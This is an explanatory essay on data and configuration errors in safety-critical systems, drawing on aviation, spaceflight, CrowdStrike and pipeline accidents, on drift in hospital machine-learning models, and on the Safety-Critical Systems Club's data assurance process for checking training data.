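Settings that suit one system may be dangerous on another. On 5 December 2012, the US military lost an MQ-9 Reaper, a remotely piloted aircraft, in an unpopulated part of Nevada. Staff had converted its ground control station from the older MQ-1 but left the throttle settings wrong. The station commanded reverse thrust whenever the pilot's throttle was anywhere except fully forward, and the aircraft stalled. The loss came to more than $9 million. Completing a checklist should have exposed the error, but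 the Safety-Critical Systems Club uses the case to show the limits of checklists. A test at full throttle would have missed the error, and finding it required moving the throttle through its whole range and comparing each position with the resulting command.

A wrong setting can also make an existing emergency worse. In Afghanistan in 2011, the crew of a Hermes 450 drone with an overheating engine started an automatic landing, but the drone broke off the approach because they had loaded an incorrect parameter. The engine failed as the drone climbed away. The inquiry attributed the crash to engine failure caused by a lack of oil, and listed the incorrect parameter as one of 13 contributory factors.

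The Soyuz launch from Russia's new Vostochny site on 28 November 2017 is often cited as a similar case. The rocket carried a weather satellite worth 2.6 billion roubles and 18 smaller satellites. Dmitry Rogozin, then deputy prime minister, said that somebody had programmed the rocket for a launch from Baikonur, the older site in Kazakhstan. The Club's entry follows his account.

Roscosmos, the Russian space agency, instead blamed a hidden flaw in an algorithm that had caused no trouble in decades of launches. According to Anatoly Zak's website RussianSpaceWeb, the flaw involved the angles through which the guidance systems had to turn. The rocket and its upper stage, Fregat, each had a gyroscope platform to keep track of direction, and the platforms' reference directions differed by 10 degrees. At older launch sites, the rocket rolled by no more than about 140 degrees after lift-off. The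 flight from Vostochny required about 174 degrees, which made the angle for Fregat's platform about 184.

The platform had to return to zero by the shortest route. From 174 degrees, that meant turning back to zero, but from 184 it meant turning forwards to 360, a turn of 176 degrees. Zero and 360 are the same direction, but Fregat's software treated them as a full turn apart. As a result, Fregat began an unnecessary rotation, fired its engine while pointing the wrong way, and fell into the Atlantic.

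Rogozin's account implies that loading the right launch site would fix the problem, while the technical account implies that the flight would fail even with the right site loaded. The technical account is more convincing because it explains the wrong turn step by step. It implies that the Soyuz failed much as Ariane 5 did, because untested software received a new combination of valid values.

### The Titan IV filter constant

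A wrong value caused the loss of a Titan IV rocket's payload on 30 April 1999. The rocket was carrying a military communications satellite called Milstar, and its upper stage, Centaur, used a filter to smooth measurements of how fast it was rolling. An engineer entered one of the filter's constants as −0.1992476 instead of −1.992476. Centaur lost control, used up the fuel for its steering thrusters and left the satellite in a useless orbit.

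A constant ten times too small might be expected to produce a reading ten times too small. The actual effect was far worse, as a simplified filter shows. Suppose that the filter calculates each output from the latest measurement and its own two previous outputs. When the rolling is steady, the output settles at:

measured rate × g ÷ (1 + c + b)

Here c is the constant that the engineer mistyped, and g and b are two other constants, with illustrative values g = 0.000024 and b = 0.9925.

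| | Correct constant | Constant as entered |
|---|---|---|
| c | −1.992476 | −0.1992476 |
| 1 + c + b | 0.000024 | 1.7932524 |
| Output for a steady roll of 10 degrees a second | 10 degrees a second | 0.00013 degrees a second |

With the correct constant, the three terms almost cancel, and g is chosen to match the small remainder. The wrong constant upsets this balance, and the output falls to almost zero. The US Air Force accident board likewise found that the error in effect reduced the measured roll rate to zero. Because its software did not register the roll, Centaur could not correct it.

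The checks before launch missed the error because they covered the constants the designers had specified, not the ones to be used in flight. About a week before launch, engineers at Cape Canaveral noticed that the roll readings were too low, but nobody resolved their query. The manufacturer had earlier recognized that the filter was unnecessary but left it in place for consistency between flights.

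### The CrowdStrike update

A fault in configuration data for a widely used product can affect millions of installations at once. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a new configuration file to Windows computers running Falcon, its software for detecting attacks. Computers that loaded the file crashed, and many crashed again whenever they restarted. Microsoft estimated that the update affected 8.5 million devices. Hospitals postponed operations, many family doctors in England could not open patient records, and airlines cancelled more than 5,000 flights that day.

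CrowdStrike's root cause analysis, published in August 2024, traces the crash to a mismatch between the file's rules for detecting attacks, which were defined with 21 fields, and the Falcon program, which supplied only 20 values to compare with them. Earlier rules had accepted anything in the 21st field, so the program never had to read a value for it. One of the new rules required a specific value there, so the program tried to read a 21st value from a list of 20. Because the program ran in the core of the operating system, the invalid read crashed Windows.

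CrowdStrike had checked the file with a separate program, which also assumed that Falcon would supply 21 values. Earlier tests missed the problem because their rules accepted anything in the last field. The file followed the definition, so the code was at least as much at fault as the data. The accident still shows how companies often hold configuration data to a lower standard than code. CrowdStrike released new versions of its program in stages and let customers delay them, but it sent these files to everyone at once.

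CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but staff had to repair many computers one at a time. The company has since added checks on the number of fields and begun releasing such files in stages. The disruption is well documented, but it is much harder to establish which patients it harmed.

### Comparing the defences

A checksum is a short value calculated from a file's contents. If the file changes during storage or transfer, recalculating the checksum will almost always give a different value. Reading values back means retrieving them from the equipment that will use them and comparing them with the intended values. The table matches these and three other defences with the accidents they would probably have prevented.

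| Defence | Accidents it would probably have prevented | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Checksum | Cambrian, if a corrupt database was the cause and GEST had raised an alarm | A wrong value in an undamaged file (Titan IV, Cedars-Sinai) |
| Reading values back | A400M; MQ-9; Cambrian, by a separate route | An error that is also in the list used for comparison (Titan IV) |
| Independent recalculation | Titan IV; Cedars-Sinai | Sound values that the program handles wrongly (Soyuz, on the technical account) |
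| Staged release | CrowdStrike, for nearly all computers | Faults that take months to show; single launches |
| Refusal to start without valid data | A400M | Wrong values that look valid; a failure that also disables the refusal (Cambrian) |

Checksums take little effort and are worth having, but people easily overestimate them. The simplest kind adds up the digits. The correct Titan constant and the wrong one both add up to 38, because moving the decimal point does not change the digits. A stronger checksum would give different results for the two, but this would have helped only if somebody had calculated it from the correct constant. If it was calculated after the mistake, it could only show whether the wrong constant had changed since then.

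Reading values back works only if they are read from the computer that uses them. On the Cambrian line, the signallers thought they were reading the radio block centre's memory, but they were seeing an old copy in GEST. The later check with a separate data logger removed this weakness. For the A400M, a technician would have had to read the calibration values from each engine's computer after the final installation. Checking that the installation program had finished would not have been enough, because the program could finish without restoring the files.

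Independent recalculation has to start from what the value is meant to do. A second engineer could have calculated the Titan constant from the filter's design, or applied a known roll rate to the loaded software and examined the output. At Cedars-Sinai, a physicist could have scanned a test object under the new protocol and measured the dose before the first patient arrived.

Refusing to start is a good defence when stopping is safe. An A400M without calibration data should stay on the ground, but an engine that shuts itself down in flight for the same reason could increase the danger. Stopping is also hazardous for hospital computers, as the CrowdStrike update showed. It is better for them to reject the new file, return to the last configuration that worked, and tell the operator.

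If the technical account of the Soyuz failure is correct, none of the five defences would reliably have prevented it. Preventing it would have required simulating the actual flight with the final settings for Vostochny and the software of both the rocket and the upper stage.

### Configuration data in machine learning

A machine learning system depends on several sets of configuration data. The largest is the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Others are easier to overlook because they are small and often are stored in separate files. None of the accidents above has been traced to a machine learning model, so the comparison is an analogy, but the effects of a wrong file follow directly from how machine learning systems work.

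Loading the wrong scaling constants or decision threshold can cause errors even when the model's weights are unchanged. Scaling constants convert measurements to the range that the model saw in training. Suppose a hospital model subtracts 80 from a patient's heart rate and divides the result by 20, so that 120 beats a minute becomes 2. If somebody loads the constants 100 and 40 from an older version, the same heart rate becomes 0.5, and a racing heart looks nearly ordinary. A decision threshold is the score at which the system acts. If it should be 0.2 but the installed file contains 0.5, a patient who scores 0.3 gets no alert.

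The class list names the model's outputs. Suppose a model for detecting tumours produces two scores for each image, the first for "tumour" and the second for "no tumour". The names are in a separate file, and a developer tidying that file sorts them alphabetically, which puts "no tumour" first. The developer then calculates a checksum and sends everything to the hospital. The hospital's computer calculates the same checksum and accepts the file.

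Suppose the model gives an image scores of 0.92 and 0.08. The correct answer is "tumour", but the system reports "no tumour" with a score of 0.92. Suppose also that 100 of 1,000 patients have tumours, and that with the correct list the system detects 90 of them and correctly reports no tumour in 855 of the other 900 patients. With the swapped list, it reports no tumour in those 90 patients and a tumour in each of those 855. Its accuracy drops from 94.5% to 5.5%.

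Staff would soon notice so many false alarms. A swap between two rare classes would be much harder to spot. Suppose a model distinguishes 20 conditions, and a test set of 1,000 images includes 10 images of each of two rare ones. If the model had recognised 18 of those 20 images, swapping the two conditions' names would make all 18 answers wrong, but overall accuracy would fall by only about 1.8 percentage points. Somebody who looked only at the overall score could easily miss this, even if one condition needed urgent treatment and the other needed none.

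Developers can reduce the risk by keeping the weights, class list, threshold and scaling constants in one package with a single version number, so that nobody can update one without the others. This would prevent most mismatches between versions, but not errors already in the package.

To catch those errors, the hospital needs a small set of images with known answers, including at least one for each class and some that score close to the threshold. It should run them through the whole installed system and compare the class names and exact scores with the expected results. A doctor has to supply the expected names from the patients' diagnoses. If the developer generates them with the same class list, any swapped names will also appear in the expected results, and the test will miss the error.

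## Keeping data up to date and relying on old records

Data that was correct when it was loaded can become wrong because the world it describes changes. An organisation therefore has two duties: to bring new facts into its systems on time, and to stop people and machines from using data that no longer applies. The Safety-Critical Systems Club points out that safety requirements can cover the first duty and leave out the second. An organisation can also meet one duty and fail in the other. The gas carrier Navigator Scorpio received new charts that lacked the latest corrections, and a tablet computer at Chambéry kept a figure it should have discarded.

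### The runway threshold at Kathmandu

On 4 March 2015, a Turkish Airlines Airbus A330 with 235 people on board landed in fog at Kathmandu. Its left wheels came down on the grass beside the runway and its nose gear collapsed. One passenger was slightly injured during the evacuation, and the airline wrote off the aircraft. The main source is the *Final report on the Investigation of Runway Excursion Accident of Turkish Airlines* (2015), by Nepal's Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission.

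The threshold is the start of the part of a runway where aircraft may land. On 1 January, Nepal's aviation authority announced that from 5 February it would move the threshold 120 metres north because of planned construction work. It cancelled the move on 4 February, after the deadline for the next edition of the navigation databases that aircraft carry. The database suppliers had already entered the new position, and they missed the cancellation when they prepared the following edition, so both editions placed the threshold 120 metres north of its actual position.

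The announced coordinates were also inaccurate. The authority had published the existing threshold to a thousandth of a second of arc, but gave the new one only in whole seconds. One second of longitude at Kathmandu is about 27 metres. The published point lay about 26 metres left of the centreline of a runway 46 metres wide. Assuming a runway bearing of 22 degrees, which reproduces this offset, the correct longitude would have ended in about 13.85 seconds. The authority published 13, so somebody probably cut off the decimals instead of rounding to 14, which would have put the point within a couple of metres of the centreline.

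Two days before the accident, another Turkish Airlines crew reported that their instruments had shown a perfect approach while the aircraft was too high and to the left. Both observations fit the wrong coordinates, since aiming 120 metres farther along the runway puts an aircraft about six metres too high on a typical three-degree approach. The airline had not acted on the report by 4 March. It knew that the authority had cancelled the move and had told the pilots to use the visibility limit for the old threshold, but the database did not reflect the cancellation.

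The pilots abandoned their first approach because they could not see the runway. On the second, they continued below the height at which they had to see it or climb away, and left the autopilot on until 14 feet above the ground. The commission named the decision to continue as the probable cause. It listed the pilots' probable fixation on landing and the worsening fog as contributory factors, but did not list the data. The Club's entry attributes the off-centre touchdown to the database, and ICAO's presentation *Lessons Learned Runway Excursion Accident of Turkish Airlines TC-JOC* lists the incorrect coordinates among the major contributing factors.

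The wheel marks suggest that the data error contributed to the accident. The right wheels touched down 21.6 metres left of the centreline and the left wheels 32.1 metres, so the middle of the aircraft was about 27 metres to the left, almost exactly the error in the database. The pilots' decision led them to land without seeing the runway in time, and the aircraft came down beside it because the coordinates were wrong. With correct coordinates, the same reckless landing would probably have begun on the runway.

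The old coordinates remained correct, so a supplier that ignored the January announcement would have had better data than one that processed it promptly. An organisation that publishes a planned change needs to know who has already used it, so that it can withdraw the change everywhere.

### Comair 5191

Comair flight 5191 crashed before dawn on 27 August 2006 at Lexington, Kentucky. The controller had cleared it to take off from runway 22, which was about 7,000 feet long, but the pilots turned onto runway 26, which was only 3,500 feet. The aircraft ran off the end and hit trees, killing 49 of the 50 people on board.

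The airport was nearing the end of a five-year construction project, and the pilots' chart, made by the company Jeppesen, had fallen behind. ALPA (2012), the submission of the American pilots' union to the investigation, describes four discrepancies:

- The chart showed taxiway A continuing across runway 26 to runway 22, but barriers closed that stretch.
- The open route to runway 22 appeared as taxiway A5, while the signs called it A.
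- The taxiway marked A4 on the chart had signs reading A6.
- The chart left out restrictions from 2001 that limited runway 26 to daytime use and barred heavier aircraft from landing or taxiing on it.

The update reached Jeppesen after business hours on Friday 23 June. The company's software notified analysts of new documents only if they arrived during working hours, so the update went unread for more than two months. The government did update its own airport directory, but the new version showed a taxiway that had not been built yet. Officials had revised the construction plan a day before the charting deadline and decided to publish the final layout early, then correct the differences through temporary notices. The data published for Kathmandu had also shown planned changes before they were made. FlightGlobal's *Comair advises crews that revised chart of airport where CRJ200 crashed* reports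 that even the chart Jeppesen issued after the crash did not match the airport's signs.

The Club repeats the official probable cause, but devotes most of its analysis to the charts and concludes that the accident shows the importance of timely data. The investigators emphasised other factors. NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* identifies the probable cause as the pilots' failure to use the available cues to establish where they were, and to check that they were on the correct runway. The contributory factors were the pilots' irrelevant conversation while taxiing and the aviation regulator's failure to require a specific clearance for every runway crossing.

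The NTSB found that the chart's taxiway names were wrong. It also found that the pilots had not received a notice about the closed taxiway, but ruled this out as a factor because they did not need the notice to find their way. It made no such ruling on the chart. Its summary page, *Attempted Takeoff From Wrong Runway Comair Flight 5191*, lists cockpit procedures, moving map displays, runway markings and air traffic control as the safety issues, but not chart updating.

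Good evidence supports the NTSB's view. The pilots had set their instruments to runway 22's heading of 227 degrees, but the aircraft was pointing at 266. During the take-off, the first officer remarked that it was "weird with no lights". Two other airliners had left from the correct runway in the previous five minutes. But ALPA cites several pilots who found the altered layout confusing that month, including the first officer of one of those two airliners, who was briefly unsure until he saw the sign for runway 22. The union had an interest in spreading the blame, but NTSB board member Deborah Hersman also wanted outdated charts listed as a contributing factor, according to Insurance Journal's *Official Blames Safety Flaws in U.S. Aviation System for Comair Crash* (2007).

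The chart was out of date, but nobody has shown that a current one would have prevented the crash. Including the missing restrictions on runway 26, which seem the most serious omission, would probably have made little difference, because pilots who believed they were on runway 22 had no reason to look up the rules for another runway. The wrong taxiway names more plausibly contributed, since they affected the part of the route where the crew made their mistake.

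### Chambéry

On 14 April 2012, a Boeing 737 flew empty from London Stansted to Chambéry in France to collect 131 passengers. Before the return flight, the commander woke the tablet that calculated take-off speeds and entered the new flight's details, but forgot the weight. According to the AAIB's *Boeing 737-33A, G-ZAPZ* (2013), the program used the weight from Stansted, about 46,300 kilograms instead of 52,900. As a result, the commander raised the nose at a speed 13 knots too low, and the tail scraped along the runway. Nobody was hurt. A broken spring in the controls also contributed, because it meant he needed only about 20 pounds of force to raise the nose, instead of about 30.

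The aircraft's flight management computer already had the correct weight and had calculated take-off speeds from it. The commander overwrote those speeds with the wrong ones without noticing the difference. Neither pilot checked the tablet's calculation.

The program discarded old figures when it was shut down, which the airline's manual explained was for safety. But the manual did not tell pilots to shut it down between flights, and restarting took 36 seconds, so they usually left it on standby. After the 2004 Halifax crash, European regulators had recommended that such programs not keep old values after a shutdown. The program at Chambéry followed that recommendation, which did not mention standby.

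Keeping the figures lets pilots recalculate after a last-minute runway change without retyping everything under pressure, which could introduce new errors. The airline and the software supplier therefore decided that the fields would start blank and go blank again only when the pilot entered a different airport. This rule clears the weight when an event makes it obsolete, whereas a six-hour time limit would have accepted the Stansted weight, which was less than three hours old. The rule still has a gap, because an aircraft that returns to the airport it has just left may take off again with less fuel or a different load.

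### The San Bruno pipeline

The weight at Chambéry had been correct for the previous flight, but the old pipeline record at San Bruno, California, had been wrong from the start. On 9 September 2010, a Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) gas pipeline burst beneath the town. The explosion and fire killed eight people and destroyed 38 homes.

PG&E installed the pipe in 1956, and the company's computer records described it as seamless. In its 2011 report on the accident, the NTSB found that the pipe had welded seams and that the burst began where a seam was welded only partway through the wall. American mills did not make seamless 30-inch-diameter pipe when this one was installed, so a knowledgeable reader could have questioned the entry without excavating the pipe.

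PG&E used its records to judge which defects a pipe might have and how to inspect it. For this line it chose a method that detects corrosion on the outside of a pipe but cannot detect an incomplete weld on the inside. Correcting "seamless" to "welded" in the records might not have changed that choice, because PG&E also relied on corrosion checks for pipe on the same line that it knew was welded. A full record would have shown that the section consisted partly of short pieces of unknown origin, which was a much stronger reason to test it.

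A wrong entry can also be more dangerous than a blank. The usual American design formula for the pressure that a steel pipe may carry is:

pressure = (2 × strength × wall thickness ÷ diameter) × location factor × seam factor

The records listed a strength of 42,000 pounds per square inch (psi) and a wall thickness of 0.375 inches. With a location factor of 0.5 for a built-up area and a seam factor of 1 for seamless pipe, the design pressure is 525 psi. For pipe of unknown strength and seam type, the design rules use 24,000 psi and a seam factor of 0.8, which gives 240 psi. The pipe burst at about 386 psi, between the two calculated pressures.

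PG&E's actual limit of 400 psi came from a different rule, which let owners of old pipelines keep the highest pressure they had used in the five years before July 1970. Under this rule, long use counted as evidence of strength. The NTSB concluded that the probable cause of the accident was poor quality control in 1956 and PG&E's inadequate programme for managing its pipelines. It also found that exempting old pipelines from pressure testing contributed to the accident.

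Long use is weak evidence that a record is correct, because use tests only some of what the record contains. Gas flows through a pipe whether the record lists it as seamless or welded, so 54 years of deliveries at San Bruno had never tested that entry. Copying a paper entry to a computer makes it look newer and more official, but nobody has examined the pipe. The pipe also changes over time, and at San Bruno the flaw grew until it reached a critical size. Similarly, Turkish Airlines used a database with the wrong coordinates for Kathmandu for a month. Pilots who could see the runway lined up by eye, so their landings did not depend on the coordinates.

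In January 2011 the NTSB told PG&E to base its pressure limits on records that were "traceable, verifiable, and complete", and to pressure-test the pipe where no such records existed. This practical rule applies to any inherited record, and it means someone has to find the original observation behind an entry, make a new one, or treat the value as unknown.

### How a model goes out of date

A trained machine learning model is also a kind of inherited record, because it preserves patterns from when its developers collected the data. If the world then changes, the model continues to apply the old patterns. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was built on and the data it receives in use. The table illustrates its three basic kinds with invented figures.

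| What changes | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| The inputs (covariate shift) | A car detects 98% of pedestrians by day and 80% at night. Nine in ten appear by day, so it detects 96.2% overall. | Half appear at night, so it detects 89%. |
| How often an outcome occurs (label shift) | A disease affects 100 of 1,000 patients. The model finds 90 of them and wrongly flags 90 healthy people, so half its alerts are right. | The disease affects 10 of 1,000. The model finds 9 and wrongly flags 99, so one alert in 12 is right. |
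| The relation between inputs and outcomes (concept drift) | Of 1,000 patients with a predicted risk of 20%, 200 die. | A new treatment halves deaths. The model still predicts 200 among similar patients, but 100 die. |

These problems have different remedies. The car needs more training examples from night driving. The disease model still distinguishes sick patients from healthy ones as well as before, so a new alert threshold may be enough. The third model needs data on recent patient outcomes, because nothing in the patients' measurements shows that the treatment has improved. In practice, the three problems often occur together.

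### Measured decline in hospitals

*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals Before and During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Wong et al., 2021) examined a widely used model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The study compared the three weeks before each hospital's first Covid-19 case with the three weeks after. Daily alerts rose by 43%, although the hospitals had 35% fewer patients because they had postponed planned operations. Alerts per patient therefore rose to about 2.2 times their earlier level (1.43 ÷ 0.65).

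The study counted alerts and did not establish how many were wrong. The remaining patients were sicker on average, and severe Covid-19 can itself cause sepsis, so some of the extra alerts may have been justified. Nurses clearly had more alerts to deal with at a very busy time. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson et al., 2021) reports that the University of Michigan's hospital switched off its sepsis model in April 2020 because of spurious alerts.

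A model can also start to miss cases it would previously have identified. *Performance drift in a mortality prediction algorithm among patients with cancer during the SARS-CoV-2 pandemic* (Parikh and colleagues, 2023) examined a model in use that identified patients who might benefit from talking about their wishes for care near the end of life. During the pandemic, it identified substantially fewer of the high-risk patients, and the decline lasted. Patients were having fewer laboratory tests, so the model may have lacked the abnormal results it relied on. Its overall ability to rank patients by risk hardly changed, so a hospital that monitored only that measure could have missed the problem.

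A model's performance can also decline slowly. In *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury* (2017), Davis and colleagues built seven models from the records of American veterans' hospitals and tested them on records from the following nine years. All seven continued to rank patients well, but they increasingly overestimated the risk. A doctor who used such a model to pick the ten patients at greatest risk would have noticed little, but one who treated everyone with a predicted risk above 10% would have treated more and more people unnecessarily.

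Other models have held up better. *Mind the Performance Gap* (Ötleş and colleagues, 2021) reports on a model that predicted a hospital-acquired bowel infection. Its ranking score, where 0.5 means guesswork, fell from 0.778 on past records to 0.767 in live use the following year. Most of this small drop came from differences in how data were supplied for training and for live use, and little came from changes over time. A fall in performance after installation therefore doesn't prove that conditions have changed.

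### Outdated road maps

Many automated cars carry detailed maps of lanes, kerbs and signs, which can become outdated as soon as the survey vehicle leaves. Suppose that one kilometre of road in 1,000 changes significantly each month, and that the map is on average six weeks old. About 0.15% of the mapped kilometres would then be wrong. A car that drives 100 kilometres a day would have roughly a 14% chance each day of encountering at least one of them. In a fleet of 1,000 such cars, about 140 would do so each day.

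The clearest allegation that an old map caused a death involves an ordinary car. In September 2022, Philip Paxson died when he drove off a collapsed bridge at night in Hickory, North Carolina. His family's lawsuit says that he was following Google Maps, that the bridge had collapsed nine years earlier, and that local people had asked Google to correct the map. If they had, Google, much like Turkish Airlines, had received a user's warning that had not yet led to a correction. The lack of barriers at the bridge was at least as important as the map.

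An automated car can compare its map with what its sensors detect, and Waymo says its cars do this and share the changes they find with the rest of the fleet. Designers still have to decide how the car should act before anyone has confirmed a change. Under a cautious rule, the map can add hazards to those the sensors detect but never remove any. The car prepares to stop for a mapped stop sign that its camera cannot see, and it stops for a barrier that its sensors detect on a road the map shows as clear. This rule will cause some needless stops, which can be dangerous on a fast road, and it gives no protection if the sensors miss a hazard that is also absent from the map. Waymo's collision with the utility pole in Phoenix shows another limit, because the car had detected the pole but rated the damage from hitting it as low.

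### Retraining a model or taking it out of use

Retraining at fixed intervals is easy to plan and suits slow changes, such as the drift in the kidney models, but it works poorly for sudden ones. A hospital that retrained its sepsis model every January would have used an outdated version for most of 2020. In years without a sudden change, it would replace a model that was working well and take on the risks of a new one for little benefit.

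A model can be retrained in response to a trigger, such as a fall in accuracy or a marked change in its inputs. Subasri and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts for the Responsible Deployment of Clinical AI Models*, using the records of 143,049 patients from seven hospitals in Toronto. Whenever they detected a shift in the data, they updated a model that predicted deaths, which improved its performance during the pandemic. They replayed old records, so the result does not show how the updates would have affected patients.

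A trigger based on outcomes can be slow. Suppose a hospital has ten sepsis cases a month and its model normally misses one. If the model gets worse and starts missing two, the hospital can't tell this from bad luck for many months. A trigger based on inputs is faster, but it may respond to harmless changes and will miss a new treatment that doesn't change the inputs.

When a model may be doing harm, the quickest response is to switch it off, as happened in Michigan. This works only if staff can still do the task without the model and know that it is off. Staff who don't know may take the absence of an alert as a sign that nothing is wrong. The hospital should decide in advance who can switch the model off, what evidence they need, and what will replace it.

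Retraining has its own risks, especially when the old model has worked well. Suppose that 50 of 100 patients with a certain pattern of results would die without early treatment. A model flags all 100, doctors treat them early, and only 20 die. A new model trained on these records will estimate the risk for that pattern at 20%. If the alert threshold is 30%, it will no longer flag such patients, and they may miss the early treatment that had lowered their risk. The asthma patients in the pneumonia data also looked safe because treatment had lowered their death rate, but here the model's own alerts prompted the treatment that changed the records.

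Vaid and colleagues (2023), in *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models in Health Care Settings*, simulated this effect with data from 130,000 intensive care admissions. They measured specificity, the share of surviving patients whom the model does not flag, while it still caught 90% of deaths. After a single retraining, specificity fell by 9% to 39%, depending on the simulated conditions. The size of the effect in real hospitals is unknown because it depends on how often doctors act on the alerts and how well the treatment works. Developers can reduce the effect by recording which patients the model flagged and what treatment followed, but these records do not show what would have happened without the alert.

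New data can also be worse than the old. Turkish Airlines would have been safer with the previous edition of its threshold data, and training data can have the same problem. Records from April 2020 describe half-empty hospitals whose patients were unusually sick, and a model fitted mainly to them might not suit any later month. A retrained model can also score better overall while getting worse on a rare condition that is missing from the recent data. Developers should therefore test the old and new versions on the same cases, including rare ones from earlier years, and keep the old version ready to reinstall.

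## Checking the data before release

Somebody has to approve a dataset before a team trains a model on it, and again whenever new records replace old ones. An engineer can check conventional software against a written specification, but a trained model's intended behavior is specified largely by its examples. The National Academies point out that this specification will always be incomplete, because nobody can collect an example of every possible input. The approver therefore needs to know where the gaps are and what harm they could cause.

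A workable procedure has five steps: list the data items, ask how each could fail, grade the harm, choose checks to suit the grade, and record the evidence. These steps follow the process of the Safety-Critical Systems Club, whose 2026 guidance rests on six principles. In plain terms, they are:

1. Work out how the data could contribute to a hazard, and write requirements to address it.
2. Keep the intent of those requirements when engineers break them down into detailed ones.
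3. Obtain evidence that the data meets the requirements.
4. Look for further hazards in the way the system uses the data.
5. Demand more confidence where the data contributes more to the risk.
6. Do all this again after any change or reuse.

The Cambrian line, whose written requirements left out the separate route to the signallers' screen, shows why the second principle is needed.

The Club says that its 2026 rewrite left the process substantially the same, and that conforming to the new edition implies conforming to earlier ones. There is at least one exception. The 2025 edition required teams to review past data accidents, but the 2026 edition uses "should", which lets a team skip the review if it documents and approves a reason. Few teams will have a good reason, since the review takes little effort. The guidewords and grading tables below come from the 2025 edition.

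### Listing the data and asking how it could fail

Suppose a dataset for a camera system that detects pedestrians contains 100,000 images from 1,000 drives, with labels on 200,000 pedestrians, of whom 1,000 are pushing bicycles. The list of data items should include the instructions given to annotators, the record of when and where each drive took place, any simulated images, and the division into training and test sets, as well as the images and labels. The Safety-Critical Systems Club advises starting with broad items and splitting them only where necessary, because a list of several hundred items is hard to review.

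The team then holds a hazard and operability study, a structured meeting in which people with different expertise apply short prompts, called guidewords, to each item. The Club's guidewords include "loss", "partial loss", "incorrect", "insufficient", "multiple" and "too late". The team combines them with the data properties, as in these examples.

| Data item | Property and guideword | Possible failure | Possible effect |
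|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | Completeness, partial loss | Annotators left people pushing bicycles unlabelled | Training treats these people as background |
| Labels | Consistency, multiple | Two labelling firms disagree on whether a scooter rider is a pedestrian | The model's classification flickers |
| Distances | Accuracy, incorrect | The clocks of the camera and laser scanner differ by 50 milliseconds | At 20 metres a second, distances are a metre out |
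| Images | Amount of data, too much | Thousands of frames show one traffic jam | A few people dominate the training |
| Test set | Intended destination, incorrect | Test images find their way into the training set | The test score is too high |

Guidewords help people think of failures, but people can still miss some. The Club describes a 2020 study whose facilitator realised that the team had missed some failures despite using guidewords. The team had considered what would happen if the system rejected a piece of bad data, but not if it went on rejecting data for a long time. Similarly, a filter that discards blurred or dark images from a training dataset may remove most of the images taken on rainy nights, the conditions for which the detector most needs training examples.

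Missing records are easy to overlook, as they were before the space shuttle Challenger broke up after launch in January 1986, when seals in one of its boosters failed in cold weather. Before the launch, engineers and managers discussed earlier flights on which seals had been damaged. The Club explains that the damage appeared at temperatures from 53 to 75 degrees Fahrenheit with no obvious pattern, but the comparison left out flights without damage. The presidential commission that investigated the accident found damage on all four flights at 63 degrees or below, and on only three of 20 flights at 66 or above. The Club claims only that the full data might have changed the decision. This caution is right, because the booster manufacturer's engineers had argued against launching even without the full data, and the launch went ahead. Someone approving a dataset should ask how many records the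 team discarded, and why.

### Grading the harm

The Club combines severity and likelihood into a data safety assurance level (DSAL), from 0 to 4. The level sets how rigorously the team must check the data, and is not an estimate of how often the data will fail.

| Severity | High likelihood | Medium | Low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor: slight injury to one or two people | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Moderate: slight injuries to several people, or one serious injury | 2 | 1 | 0 |
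| Significant: slight injuries to many people, or a few serious injuries | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Major: a number of serious injuries, or one death | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Catastrophic: several deaths | 4 | 4 | 3 |

The team judges likelihood by considering how directly a failure would lead to an accident, how much the system depends on the data, and how easily people could prevent, detect or correct an error. Each answer gives a rating of high, medium or low, and the team uses the lowest valid rating. A rating for prevention is valid only if the safeguard is in place.

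Suppose the annotators missed many people pushing bicycles at night. One death is foreseeable, so the severity is major. The likelihood is high because the failure would lead quite directly to an accident. If the car also has an independent radar that can trigger the brakes, it relies less on the labels, which makes dependency medium. The lowest rating is then medium, and the risk gets DSAL 3. If the company switches the radar braking off, as Uber did with Volvo's system, the level rises to 4 even though the dataset is unchanged. Any record of the level should therefore list the other equipment it depends on.

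Counting the lowest rating also means that one overoptimistic answer can lower the level. For example, a team might argue that wrong labels are easy to correct, which would make the likelihood low and reduce the level to 2. This rating would be valid only if the team had a reliable way of finding the wrong labels, because annotators can't correct errors that nobody has found. An approver should look most critically at whichever answer lowered the level.

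### Choosing the checks

The Club's tables match dozens of techniques with the four higher levels. The following five are especially relevant to training data.

| Check | DSAL 1 | DSAL 2 | DSAL 3 | DSAL 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspecting the data by hand | Highly recommended | Highly recommended | Highly recommended | Highly recommended |
| Comparing it with physical measurements | Recommended | Recommended | Highly recommended | Highly recommended |
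| Statistical sampling | Consider | Recommended | Highly recommended | Highly recommended |
| Tracing it to its source | Consider | Recommended | Highly recommended | Highly recommended |
| Independent check by another person or system | Consider | Consider | Recommended | Highly recommended |

For the pedestrian detector, a team could make a physical comparison, like the dose measurement that Cedars-Sinai needed, by having people walk past the car at measured distances and checking whether the labels agree with the measurements. Tracing means being able to identify the drive, camera and annotator behind each label. A team that finds one careless annotator can then review all of that person's work.

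The table's rules on independent checks at DSAL 3 seem too lenient. Such checks would have been useful for catching wrong aircraft weights, so it would make sense to require one for any label that a pedestrian's life depends on.

### Failure analysis made for machine learning

The Club's process starts from the data items, whereas Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues start from the steps of the work in *Introducing The ML FMEA* (2025). Most of them work for Torc Robotics, which develops self-driving lorries, and Seifert works for the testing company TÜV Rheinland. They took failure mode and effects analysis, which factories use to find weak points in a production process, and adapted it to a machine learning pipeline of eleven steps, from requesting data to analysing feedback from the installed model.

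For each step, Schmitt and colleagues list possible failures and remedies. For example, if a request for data goes out late, the team may collect images in the wrong season, so the request should state the required season. This failure is easy to miss when studying the finished dataset, because every image may be sharp and every label correct. The Club's guidewords are better for finding faults in an item that passes through several steps, such as a labelling instruction that one firm has and another does not. The two methods work well together because each can reveal faults that the other misses.

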